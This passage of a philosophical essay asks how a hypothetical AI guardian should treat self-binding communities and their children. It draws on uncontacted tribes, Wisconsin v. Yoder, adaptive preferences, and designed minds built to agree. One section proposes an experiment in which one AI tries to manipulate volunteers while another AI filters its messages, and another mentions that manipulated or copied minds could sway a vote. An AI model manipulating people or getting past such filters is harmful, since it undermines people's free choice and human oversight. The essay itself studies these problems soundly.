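Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, therefore keeps outsiders away but lets isolated people come out if they wish. In November 2026, about twenty uncontacted Awá walked up to a government outpost in Maranhão state, accepted some yams and went back into the forest. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did uncontacted Awá tribe members visit an outpost in Brazil?* explains that Funai's rules apply to visitors, not to the Awá. Visitors need permission and current vaccinations, and may not approach the group or disturb even an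 abandoned shelter.

The Awá may not have come out freely. Survival International thinks they might have asked for food because loggers and ranchers are closing in on their land. A border that opens only from the inside seems to solve the symmetry problem, but it protects people's choices only if nobody is forcing them out.

Governments also struggle to keep outsiders away. The campaign group Survival International estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of uncontacted groups and mining about 40%, and warns that half could be gone within ten years, according to CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*. India bans anyone from coming within three miles of North Sentinel Island, but in March 2025 an American YouTuber landed there for about five minutes and left a can of Diet Coke. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?* reports that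 he risked five years in prison but paid a fine of 15,000 rupees, about $161, and published a video of the trip in May 2026.

Peru has eight reserves for isolated peoples, with 19 control posts and 59 protection agents. In 2024 the Mashco Piro used bows and arrows to kill two loggers who had entered their territory. A year later, according to The Independent's *Uncontacted Amazon tribe enters another village*, a logging company with a government licence was still working next to them. The state was guarding the territory while profiting from logging at its edge, a conflict of interest that a guardian would need to avoid.

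A superintelligence could stop every dinghy and logging truck from reaching an isolated people, but it would find it harder to tell them what they are missing. International law requires the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples before anyone starts work on their land, but nobody can approach an isolated group to ask without endangering it. For the same reason, nobody can tell a Sentinelese mother that a vaccine exists, so although isolation protects her people's way of life, she can't weigh it against the alternatives.

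The risk of infecting such groups is a strong reason to leave them alone, but a guardian might one day remove that risk, perhaps by talking to them through a machine that carries no germs. It would then have to decide whether to tell them about medicine. Telling them could save children but end the group's way of life within a generation. The abstaining community raises a milder form of the same problem, because its founders already know that hospitals exist.

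### Evidence that would settle the question

Persuasion would be the easiest spillover to test. Researchers could have one AI try to talk volunteers into something harmless, such as giving up coffee for a year, while another AI filtered its messages. The messages would include plain facts about how to leave the study. If the filter stopped most of the manipulation and let nearly all of those facts through, borders could be selective, as Aggarwal hopes. If it could stop manipulation only by blocking almost everything, communities would have to choose between protecting their culture and letting members find out how to leave. Researchers would need to repeat the test as AI improved, because newer systems might get past a filter that had worked before.

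The most useful evidence on growth would be how long laggards take to copy the leader once AI does most research. If they still caught up within a few years, a guardian could largely leave trade alone. If the delay grew and one country or bloc passed half of world output, the guardian would need to secure reserved shares early, before the leader became strong enough to refuse them. Ifft and Gao call for more detailed work on Amish land prices. Studying places like Lancaster County, where cheap land has run out, could show how neighbours get on when a growing community can no longer expand nearby.

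The decision to open space depends on whether the first arrivals could keep others out. If latecomers could still reach good orbits and plenty of sunlight, the guardian could open space fairly soon. To test whether inspectors can find a dangerous weapons laboratory without searching everyone's home, investigators could hide harmless imitations of one among real laboratories.

No advance test could show what a merged community would want after a thousand years. But the guardian could learn something about the merger's effects by first letting the valley merge only as far as its members could still separate, then measuring how its neighbours' rents, laws and beliefs changed over twenty or thirty years. If the neighbours were already losing options by then, the guardian could still stop the merger.

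## Children born into a community that has bound itself

Even if the guardian could seal off the covenant island so well that no outsider ever lost an option because of it, that would not help the island's 12,000 children, who will live under the law for longer than their parents. But parents make most of the important decisions in any young child's life, and few people think a six-year-old should choose her own school or religion. It is harder to say which of these decisions parents may make permanently.

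### Rights held in trust

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard account in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). Children share some rights with adults, such as the right not to be assaulted, and have others because they depend on adults, such as rights to food and shelter. Feinberg added a third group, the adult rights that a child can't use yet. A baby can't practise a religion or choose a job, so adults hold these rights in trust for her until she can. Feinberg called this group the right to an open future.

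Someone violates a right in trust by doing something now that will stop the child from using it as an adult. In Feinberg's example, anyone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old who cannot yet walk would already violate her right to walk down the pavement. *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001), an essay on Feinberg, notes that the trustee protects a child's rights partly against the child herself. A ten-year-old islander who begged for unshakeable faith would therefore have to wait until she was an adult.

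It is much harder to say how many options a child should have. In some passages Feinberg wants the child to reach adulthood with as many as possible, and in others he asks only that certain key options stay open. In *The child's right to an open future?*, the philosopher Claudia Mills (2003) objects that every upbringing rules out some futures. A girl who practises the violin four hours a day can't also train as a gymnast, and if she instead tries each for only a month, she will probably never be good at either.

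Joseph Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) gives two more examples. A sect admits only people whose parents had them baptised as infants, and a father turns down its offer to baptise his daughter. A mother takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Each parent permanently, or almost permanently, closes an option for their child, yet it seems absurd to say that either has violated the child's rights.

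Millum finds it plausible that children should have a reasonable range of options, but he denies that Feinberg's argument shows which ones. Cutting off a baby's legs wrongs her immediately, even if she would never have walked, so we can learn little about schools from the example. Feinberg also seems to argue that because an adult may make certain choices for herself, nobody may make them for her while she is a child. Millum replies that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides when she is able to decide. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu a pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further and argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind. Any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

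The pen example seems too weak to support this conclusion. If a man buries a bomb with a thirty-year timer under a playground, he wrongs the people it kills, even if they were all born after he buried it. So an act can violate a right that someone acquires only later. But Millum is right that this does not settle the number of options, and each one still needs its own argument.

The covenant law itself raises an easier question, because the AI will still be applying it when an island child turns nineteen. By then she is an adult, and if the AI keeps her on the island, it violates her rights directly. Feinberg's idea of a trust matters more for things adults do to her in childhood that she can't undo, such as leaving an illness untreated or never teaching her to read.

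### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) is the best-known U.S. Supreme Court ruling on what parents may leave out of their children's schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one a Conservative Amish Mennonite, kept their children at home after eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. A county court fined them $5 each. The fathers argued that sending the children to high school would endanger the whole family's salvation. They accepted eight years of basic schooling, after which Amish teenagers learn farming and housekeeping by doing them.

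The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It held that a state may override a sincere religious practice only for an interest of the highest order that it can't serve in another way. Wisconsin argued that schooling prepares children to be citizens and to support themselves. The justices agreed that both aims mattered, but thought one or two more years of school would add little, since the Amish had supported themselves in America for more than 200 years. The sociologist John Hostetler testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish church community, and Wisconsin called no witness to contradict him.

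Wisconsin also argued that some children would leave the Amish and be badly prepared. Chief Justice Burger called this highly speculative, because the state had no specific evidence about how many left or how they fared. Yet Justice White, who voted with him, believed the same record contained evidence that many children left when they came of age. White thought the case was close. He wrote that some of these children might want to be physicists or ballet dancers, and that a state may reasonably want to give them an alternative to the life they grew up with.

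Burger had a better answer to the claim that two more years of school would let children choose intelligently between the Amish and the outside world. He argued that if the state could require those years to save a child from her parents, it would influence her religious future and might decide it. A guardian faces the same difficulty, because it shapes a child whether it sends her to school or leaves her at home. But leaving her at home is harder to reverse. A high-school graduate can come back and farm, whereas a farmer of forty with six children will find it hard to go back to school. The Amish would reply that people learn to live their way as teenagers, so the graduate might never fit in again.

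Justice Douglas dissented in part, complaining that his colleagues had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and ignored the children's. He argued that if a child was mature enough to have her own view, a court should hear it before letting her parents impose theirs. Frieda Yoder, who was fifteen, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, and he wanted new hearings for them. He thought it would be practical to ask every school-age Amish child in Wisconsin, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

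The majority answered that the children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had never claimed their parents were keeping them from school against their will. It left open what should happen if a child did want to go.

Douglas's proposal helps a child who already disagrees with her parents more than one who has never met anyone who does. Frieda, who was fifteen, gave her evidence at her own father's trial, where it would have been hard to say that he was wrong. A guardian could at least ask a child for her views in private.

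### After *Yoder*

None of the three communities would clearly have qualified for the exemption the Amish won. All three children in *Yoder* had finished eight years of public school, and White said he would have seen the case very differently if their religion had forbidden school altogether. The court also relied on the Amish record of three centuries, which a new community can't match. It protected only religious ways of life, and Burger wrote that Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond would not have counted because his reasons were "philosophical and personal". If the plateau farmers gave up machines for similar reasons, they would have no claim. Douglas rejected the restriction to religion, and a guardian that has to be fair to every community should probably reject it too.

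In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Yoder* to lessons in ordinary public schools. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into lessons for young children. At first the school board told parents when teachers would use the books and let them withdraw their children, but it stopped within a year, saying that the growing number of requests disrupted classes. Parents of several faiths sued. The court ruled six to three that they were entitled to notice and to withdraw their children from the lessons while the case continued.

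The majority used a phrase from *Yoder* to ask whether the lessons posed "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs that parents wanted to pass on. It held that *Yoder*'s principle was general, though the lower courts had treated the case as a ruling about the Amish alone. When a policy burdens parents in this way, even if it applies to everyone, the government must show that the policy serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly tailored to that interest.

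A guardian that taught island children how to leave could easily fail the first part of this test, because the lesson would undermine some of what their parents teach. It might still pass the rest. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the child's age matters, as does whether the school presents material neutrally or presses children to conform. The Maryland school board had also weakened its case by letting children miss other lessons. A guardian that gave the same short, factual lesson to every fifteen-year-old in every community would avoid that mistake. It would also have a stronger reason than the board did, because an island child might have no other way to find out that she can leave.

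A Canadian case suggests that children can miss out on a basic education when nobody checks what they learn. Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein grew up among the Tash Hasidim, a strict Jewish community in Boisbriand, near Montreal. Lowen testified that when he left school he had never heard of science and could not read or write English or French, according to CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020). In 2016, six years after leaving the community, the couple asked a Quebec court to declare that the community's schools were operating illegally and that the province had failed the children who attended them.

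In December 2020 Justice Martin Castonguay rejected the couple's suit. He accepted that they had not received the education the law promised them, as TJL's *Judgment regarding hasidic schools* reports, but he thought Quebec had since dealt with the problem, because Hasidic parents could now register their children as home-schoolers and get them extra secular lessons. The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple’s suit over lack of secular education* reports that he considered this programme a success, but notes that the newspaper report it relied on did not explain how he had measured that success. According to TJL, the couple did not appeal.

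Burger had doubted that people who left the Amish would be badly equipped for life outside. But a man who can't read either of the languages spoken around him is plainly badly equipped, and a court ruling when he was forty would not have changed the schooling he had as a child. So someone has to check on children's schooling while they are still young enough to benefit.

New Yorkers have argued about Hasidic schools for more than a decade. State law requires private schools to teach secular subjects to a standard substantially equivalent to that of public schools, and critics, many of them former pupils, say that some boys' schools fall far short. In 2025 the state's highest court upheld regulations meant to enforce the rule, but that year legislators also gave the schools more time and easier ways to comply.

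### What children hear about other communities

Nozick recognised that children were a problem for his framework. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he says that somebody must make sure they learn about the range of alternatives, but that their community may think it important to keep them from hearing about a sexually permissive community a hundred miles away. He doesn't say how to resolve this conflict. He had already ruled out compulsory information programmes as a way to protect adults from their own bad choices.

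Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* argues that UniGov's free flights out are not enough for children, because an abused child may be too young to know that she can leave, or may believe that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on raising children, and one of its representatives teaches every child about the other communities and how to get to the nearest place where she can ask to leave. The list of communities starts with the capital, which admits anyone, and ends with a reminder that she can found her own if enough people will join her.

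This is an exception to Alexander's rule that each community decides how much outside information it receives. He describes the class as offering a basic view of the world without brainwashing, but communities disagree about what that would be. If the teacher presents the covenant faith as one option among forty, the parents will say she has taught their children to treat it as a matter of taste. If she lists the jobs and housing on the mainland but doesn't mention damnation, they will say she has left out the most important fact about moving there.

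The guardian can't settle that dispute, but it can keep the class narrow. It could tell children which places would admit them, how to get there and what help they would receive, then leave the rest to their parents. Some children would need more than this to imagine a different life, and the guardian would face Nozick's difficulty again as soon as it tried to provide more.

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about schools in general. William Galston thinks a liberal state should protect diversity rather than try to make everyone autonomous. It may require children to learn enough to earn a living and take part in public life, but not to become sceptical about their parents' way of life. Amy Gutmann argues in *Democratic Education* (1987) that neither parents nor the state may use education to suppress rational deliberation about different ways of life. She thinks children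 should learn to think critically about several of these, including some that their parents reject.

Stephen Macedo defends a similar position in discussing *Mozert v. Hawkins*, a case in which Christian parents in Tennessee objected to school readers that exposed their children to other faiths and opinions. Macedo thinks a federal appeals court was right to rule against the parents in 1987. He thinks children who will govern a country together need to learn to get on with people whose beliefs they think are false. *Mahmoud* makes such cases harder for schools to win, because the justices held that calling a lesson mere exposure does not settle whether it burdens parents.

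Gutmann and Macedo rely heavily on shared citizenship, so their case is weaker in an archipelago, where an islander never votes with mainlanders and can't even vote to change her own law. Galston's minimum looks more suitable, but it isn't very small if she must have a real chance to leave. A girl can't compare the island with the mainland unless she can think about the island as an outsider might. A school that followed Galston would teach her the mainland's language and enough arithmetic to get a job there, while one that followed Gutmann would also ask her to argue against the marriage law.

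### Amish children who stay

If most children raised in a strict community stay as adults, its founders may say that the children have consented too. The Amish are the obvious test of this claim because they baptise adults, usually in late adolescence, and young people promise to keep the church's rules only when they are baptised. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no promise and is usually not shunned.

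Estimates of how many people left the Amish varied widely at the time of *Yoder*. Douglas cited Hostetler's finding that 30% had left one church in Pennsylvania, and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. More recent researchers have mostly used Amish church directories, which list each household's grown children and record whether they are Amish. The researchers count how many of those old enough to have decided chose to join. A directory may miss families who have left altogether, and it doesn't record why anyone stayed.

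In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell studied the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio. Roughly 97% of children stayed in the strict Andy Weaver churches, compared with about 86% in the Old Order and 60% in the more permissive New Order. In an earlier study of a settlement in northern Indiana, Thomas Meyers found that people who had gone to public schools were more likely to leave than those who had gone to Amish schools.

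These figures don't show whether people were free to leave. Suppose two communities each have 100 young people. In the first, 90 like the life and the other ten leave. In the second, 40 like it and 60 want to leave, but only ten dare to. A directory would show 90% staying in both. Retention can therefore be high whether or not people are free to leave. It can also be low in either case, since a harsh community may drive people out.

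The Holmes County churches share the same shops, roads and local employers, so differences in the outside world explain little of the gap between them. The strict churches may inspire more devotion, or their children may find it harder to leave because life outside differs more from how they were raised. Meyers's result is also ambiguous. Public school may show children other ways to live, but parents who choose it may already have been less committed.

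A guardian could learn more by making it easier to leave. If it offered every young adult a home and an income elsewhere, and retention fell only from 90% to 88%, most of those who stayed probably wanted to. If retention fell to 50%, many had been stuck. Neither result would show whether the community had taught its children what to want. The Amish also have an advantage over the island, because someone who finds one church too strict can often join a milder one nearby and still be Amish.

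### The plateau

Suppose the abstaining community has 1,500 births a year, and 2% of these children die before adulthood of diseases that doctors across the border could cure. A right to leave at eighteen would not help these children, who number thirty a year, or 3,000 in a century.

The reasoning in *Yoder* does not protect the parents here. The court let the Amish keep their children out of high school partly because nobody had shown that this harmed the children's health. It also said that a state may limit parents whose decisions endanger a child's health or safety. American courts regularly order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. A guardian could similarly treat a sick child in a clinic at the border and then send her home. Her parents would not have to use the technology themselves, though many would still feel that the guardian had broken the vow for them.

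The limit of this duty is less clear. Doctors outside might one day be able to prevent ageing, and then every death on the plateau would be from a curable condition. The guardian could treat anything likely to kill or seriously disable a child before she is old enough to decide for herself. It would leave treatments that can wait, such as those against ageing, until she can accept or refuse them.

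The farmers also need their children to farm. Generation ships, spacecraft on which several generations would live and die before arrival, are an extreme version of this. In a 2016 *Aeon* essay, the philosopher Neil Levy pointed out that such a voyage works only if most children born aboard train as the next crew. They might choose between cooking, gardening and engineering, but not a project other than the voyage. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015), descendants of the first crew find that they can't settle at their destination, and some of them take the ship back toward Earth.

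A crew's only excuse for limiting its children's choices is that everybody may die if nobody learns to run the engines. The plateau founders don't have that excuse. If half their children left to work in the city, some farms would fail and the way of life might end, but the guardian could feed and house everyone who remained, so the children should not have to stay to keep the community going.

### The valley

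In the merging valley, adults may connect a baby to the shared mind before she has a mind of her own. The closest existing argument is about genetic design. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents selecting a child's genes to suit their own preferences. A teenager can decide that her piano lessons were her mother's ambition and give them up, but she can't give up her genes in the same way. Habermas fears that a child whose genes were chosen could not see herself as the sole author of her life. She and her parents also could not be equals in the usual sense, because they designed her and she can never design them. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, where parents can reasonably presume the child would agree.

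Critics reply that nobody chooses her own genes, and that a girl whose parents selected her for musical talent can still become a lawyer. This reply is much less convincing in the valley, where a baby who joins the shared mind at birth may never become someone who could take up either. Millum describes a weak form of the right to an open future, which he thinks would be largely uncontroversial among philosophers. It protects only a child's development into someone able to make her own decisions, but even that seems to forbid connecting the baby to the shared mind.

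A baby with her own brain would have developed a separate mind if the adults had left her alone, so it would be a poor answer for the merged mind to say that it deprived nobody because no separate child ever existed. That may be true of a mind that begins inside the merged one, but that case raises the harder question of whether anyone can consent when someone else designed her to agree.

The guardian could make the valley wait until she is grown, but waiting can remove options too. Millum notes that some skills are very hard to learn after childhood. Deaf children who receive cochlear implants (electronic hearing devices) generally learn spoken language better if surgeons operate early, so parents who wait for the child to decide have already limited her later choice. People who first join a shared mind at eighteen might likewise never fully adapt to it. A part-time, removable link could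 be a compromise if she also spends enough time alone to develop a mind that can refuse the next step.

### The island

By Millum's account, Covenant parents who teach their daughter that leaving is an unthinkable sin would not violate in advance the autonomy right she will have as an adult, because adults have no right that other people never influence what they want. Brainwashing her until she can't think for herself is different, because it damages her ability to make decisions at all. On this view, the parents may teach her that leaving is a sin, but they may not alter her brain so that she can never doubt it.

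Much of what a strict school does lies between these two. A rough test would be whether a sixteen-year-old can explain why a sensible person might leave the community, even if she is sure that person would be wrong. If nobody in her class can, the school has probably weakened their judgment as well as shaped their beliefs. Clever pupils might pass by reciting an acceptable answer, and the guardian would have to be careful not to mistake firm faith for weakened judgment.

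Founders of all three communities could object that these particular children would never have existed without the community. Even if that means the founding did not make the children worse off, it does not excuse treating them badly once they are born.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is guaranteed contact with the outside world. Alexander's class is one form of it, and a private yearly conversation from the age of twelve would be another. Guaranteed contact needs to come first, because the other remedies are of little use to a child who doesn't know about them. Strict parents will resist it more than any other remedy.

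A choice at adulthood comes next. Amish adult baptism suggests that nobody should count as a member until she asks to join. But an eighteen-year-old who has never spent a night off the island knows little about what she is refusing, so the guardian might offer her a paid year elsewhere with a right to come back. Taking an optional year would mark her as a doubter, but if the year were compulsory, the guardian would be sending devout young adults away against their will. A short visit for everybody, with a longer stay for anyone who wants it, would reduce both problems.

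A rule that delays bodily changes until a child is grown fits the merging community best, and it also covers covenant parents who want to give a child unshakeable faith. The rule should apply only to changes that the child can't reverse and can safely do without until then. Otherwise it would stop surgeons from repairing a baby's heart.

An endowment would turn Feinberg's metaphor into an actual trust fund. If the guardian paid in $3,000 a year from birth and the fund earned 3% above inflation, a child would have about $70,000 at eighteen. This would cost $36 million a year for the island's 12,000 children. Each child should receive the money whether she stays or leaves, as with the yearly payments for adults. Paying it in instalments until she is thirty would make it harder for the elders to expect the whole sum as a gift when she joins.

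| Remedy | Covenant child | Merging child | Abstaining child | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed outside contact | A factual class and private conversations | Regular time with people who have separate minds | A class, and a doctor she can see | Parents may regard any outside account as hostile |
| A choice at adulthood | No membership until she asks for it, after time off the island | No full merger until she asks for it | A chance to live in the city and return | Her upbringing still shapes what she chooses |
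| Delay of bodily changes | No alteration that prevents doubt | Only removable links in childhood | Does not apply to urgent treatment | Some abilities may develop only in childhood |
| An endowment | Money to start again elsewhere | Computing power or income to live separately | Money for housing and training | It can't replace schooling she missed |

A community might refuse all of this. The guardian could then take the children away, but that would risk repeating the harm of Canada's residential schools. A milder option is to withhold what the founders want from it. The guardian can refuse to make their law permanent, or to keep technology off the plateau forever, until they let their children see a doctor and learn how to leave. If a child were in immediate danger, this would not be enough, and the guardian would still have to go in and get her.

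## Later selves, copies and minds made to agree

Every remedy for the island's children assumes that some of them may one day want to leave. A community that hoped to keep everyone could try to remove that desire. Founders could alter their own brains, as some on the covenant island already plan to. Members could lose interest in places they can't reach. The community could also fill up with minds that never had a doubt. None of this requires force, and the guardian might never receive a complaint.

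### Binding a later self

John Stuart Mill thought adults should be free to run their own lives, even badly, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we leave people alone out of respect for their freedom to choose, and this man gives up all future use of that freedom in a single choice. He concluded that freedom can't include the freedom not to be free. He thought the argument applied well beyond slavery, and doubted whether any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should leave people no way to back out.

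Mill's remedy for slavery contracts was for the law to refuse to enforce them. That works for a founder who only vows to obey the covenant forever, because the guardian can decline to send her back if she leaves. It doesn't work for a founder who edits her brain, since nobody has to enforce the edit. A guardian that followed Mill's reasoning would have to prevent the operation, or at least refuse to perform it. The founders could reply that an edited woman is not a slave, because she still chooses her own work and friends and has lost only the power to doubt one set of beliefs. But on this island, those beliefs govern marriage, property and schooling.

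Nozick would let people sell themselves into slavery, and he would also allow the edit. He added that a free system would let someone commit herself permanently never to sell herself. Before moving to the island, a cautious founder could use the same freedom to rule out any alteration of her brain, in case the elders later kept pressing her until she agreed.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a more complicated case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having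 ceased to exist. In middle age he begs her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

A guardian that had promised the founders to hold them to their vows would be in the wife's position. If only the earlier self can cancel the promise, and the earlier self no longer exists, nobody can cancel it.

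Parfit's view of persons also gives the guardian a reason to refuse. He thinks the connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that when they are weak, harming one's later self is somewhat like harming someone else. The young Russian gives away only land, but the founder would fix her later self's beliefs. Doing that to a stranger would wrong the stranger, so if the woman she will be at seventy is nearly a stranger, she shouldn't do it to her either. The founder can reply, with good reason, that the edit keeps the two selves close. By the Russian's standard, she survives as long as she keeps her ideals, and there will be no disappointed seventy-year-old asking to have her old mind back.

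Mill's argument counts against letting founders edit their capacity to reconsider, Nozick's allows it, and both sides can use Parfit's example. The founder's answer to Parfit seems too convenient, because she gets the older woman's agreement by making sure that nobody who might have disagreed will ever exist. Ulysses did something milder when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens. The ropes stopped him from going to them but didn't remove his wish to go, and the crew untied him afterwards. A founder could ask the guardian not to arrange her departure until she had requested it three times over a year. That would keep her from abandoning her vow because of one bad month, while leaving her able to change her mind.

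### Contentment without alternatives

Most people who stop wanting to leave a place do so without an operation. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described how this can happen, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called the result an adaptive preference. The fox's tastes change without his noticing, unlike those of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. The fox feels better, but he is no freer than before. In much the same way, an islander who grew up without a boat may come to find the mainland vulgar.

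This is why contentment is only weak evidence of freedom. Suppose 95% of people in communities they could easily leave say they are content, and 90% of people in communities they can't leave say the same, having adapted. Hearing one member say she is content then raises the odds that she is free to leave by only about 6%. A complaint is more informative, because it halves those odds. Contentment isn't a sign of oppression either, since on these figures nearly everyone in the free communities also reports being content.

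Elster also explained when we can rule adaptation out. If someone knows she is free to do a thing and free not to do it, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped her wish. This is a strong argument for effective exit, which removes the cause of adaptation as well as helping those who already want to leave. Adapted tastes may persist for a while after people become free to leave, so the guardian would also want to know what happens when they try something else. Elster noted that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances do, while preferences that come from experience don't. An islander who prefers the mainland after a year there, and the island again a month after coming home, is probably adapting each time. If she has lived in both places and keeps preferring the island wherever she is, her preference deserves much more weight.

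However, Elster's condition rules out only one explanation of a wish. A designed mind could have every alternative open to it and still want exactly what its designer chose.

### Minds that begin by agreeing

Ramsahoye remarks that states could one day manufacture members whose values are "aligned by construction", and would then not need to stop anyone from leaving. The covenant community could do this by designing new minds or by copying its most loyal members. The closest philosophical debate is about AI servants who love their work.

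Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that want to serve people. Humans enjoy tea because of how they evolved, and he thinks a robot designed to love the smell of clean laundry would be no stranger. Nobody forces the robot to do laundry, and designing its desires overrides no earlier wishes, because it had none. Changing an existing person's desires against her will, by contrast, would plainly be wrong. But Petersen also thinks that being able to reject one's own desires is probably part of being a person. If the robot reasons its way to giving up laundry, as priests do with sex, it must be free to stop, and making it continue would be slavery. This reasoning would let the founders create devout minds, but it doesn't support creating minds that can't lose their faith.

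*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020) proposes stricter rules for any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human. Its makers should give it a proper sense of its own worth. Making a creature like the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that begs diners to eat it would break this rule. Covenant minds could easily satisfy it by regarding themselves as the founders' equals. They would have more trouble satisfying another rule, that the makers should give the AI a long opportunity to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

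Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the second rule with two conscious spacecraft. As soon as it wakes, Sun Probe sets off joyfully into the Sun to collect data, a mission that will destroy it. Second Probe makes the same flight for the same reasons, but only after growing up with robot parents, going to school, meeting others who live differently and choosing a career in solar science. The two may be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, though they don't claim that Sun Probe has no freedom. A mind that wakes up already believing in the covenant is like Sun Probe, while a convert who came to the island at forty is like Second Probe.

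Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) comes closest to the problem of exit, because he stipulates that his AI servants could leave at any time but never will. He argues that creating them nonetheless impairs their autonomy. One of his reasons comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that a maker compels a mind if he implants a desire it can't shed. People can't shed their desire for food either, but they can shed many of their other desires. Bales points out that the implanted desire need not be servile. Mele's account therefore also covers covenant minds, even though they serve a law and have no master. Bales suspects that it is wrong to create beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality".

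The founders might again answer that nobody is worse off, because these minds would otherwise not exist. Bales replies that an act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. If a husband thinks his wife should eat something healthier and changes her order while she is out of the room, he may wrong her even if she enjoys the meal just as much.

### A million new members

Suppose the 50,000 covenant founders make a million minds that endorse the law from the moment they wake. The community holds a secret ballot on whether to keep the covenant, and all the new minds vote to keep it, so it would win with 95% of the vote even if every founder voted against it. The guardian also keeps the harbour open for ten years, and nobody leaves.

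The community has satisfied the formal exit right, since nobody has stopped anyone from leaving. It can also satisfy effective exit, which is supposed to be more demanding. If the guardian makes each mind a private offer every year, pays it an income, protects it from retaliation and reserves a computer for it on the mainland, the community has met every requirement of effective exit.

William Galston's stricter conditions, which also cover comparison and brainwashing, do slightly better. The new minds may fail the comparison condition if they can describe life on the mainland but can't take it seriously as a life for themselves. It is harder to say that anyone brainwashed them, because they had no earlier mind for anyone to alter. Effective exit removes obstacles between a member and something she wants, so it doesn't help minds that cannot come to want it.

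The perfect record should make the guardian suspicious. If each of the million minds had an independent one in 10,000 chance of leaving within the ten years, we would expect about a hundred to leave, and the chance that none did would be roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴. So either these minds are far less likely to leave than members of any known human community, or their decisions aren't independent. If they are all recent copies of one woman, their million refusals provide little more evidence than hers alone.

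A community needs far fewer than a million minds to change a result. Suppose the covenant comes up for renewal and 30,000 founders want it to lapse, while 20,000 want to keep it. If the 20,000 control the computers, they can win by making just 10,001 loyal minds before polling day.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They also warn that consent may not protect even AIs as capable as human adults, particularly if someone has engineered the consent, or if one unusually compliant AI copies itself into a huge underclass because there is a market for compliance.

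Copying a mind is harder to object to than designing one to agree. If a founder considered other ways of life for twenty years before choosing the covenant, her copy remembers doing so, and it may change its mind later just as she may. There may be nothing wrong with any single copy, but the community could pick its 100 most loyal founders and copy each 10,000 times. That would manipulate the makeup of the population even though no individual had been manipulated, and a guardian that examined the copies one at a time would miss it. The guardian should also watch for a community that restarts its copies from the original file every January, since no copy would have more than a year to reconsider.

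### Testing whether agreement counts

A guardian could ask whether the mind might have come to disagree. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, points out that a mind could have the capacity to reject its designers' values and yet practically never do so. He therefore suggests the stronger requirement that AI persons actually tend to reconsider those values critically. Parents can't be sure that their children will keep their beliefs, and he thinks the makers of an AI person shouldn't be sure either.

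The guardian could test for this by starting 1,000 minds of the same design and giving each a different early life, many of them off the island. If none rejected the covenant, the guardian could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such minds ever would in similar conditions. Even the strictest Amish churches in Holmes County lose about ten times that share of their children. But the experiment would create 1,000 people who would need homes and rights afterwards. The result also depends on what the guardian counts as a fair challenge, because a persuasive enough AI might talk anybody out of anything. Some firmness is also harmless, since most decent people could never come to approve of torturing children and nobody thinks this makes them less free.

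Another possible test is whether someone made the mind so that it would agree. This is close to Bales's concern about beings that others create for their own purposes, and the 10,001 voters clearly fail it. The test works less well when motives are mixed. Many religious parents have children partly to pass on their faith, and the founders may sincerely believe that they are giving the new minds the best possible life. Bales suspects that a maker can choose a being's goals without impairing its autonomy if the maker does so for the sake of its flourishing and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. The founders would claim to meet the first condition, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. The test can also pass minds that are equally unable to leave. If a mainland company, with no thought of the covenant, sold minds with unshakeable faith, one that settled on the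 island would be no freer to leave than one the founders had ordered.

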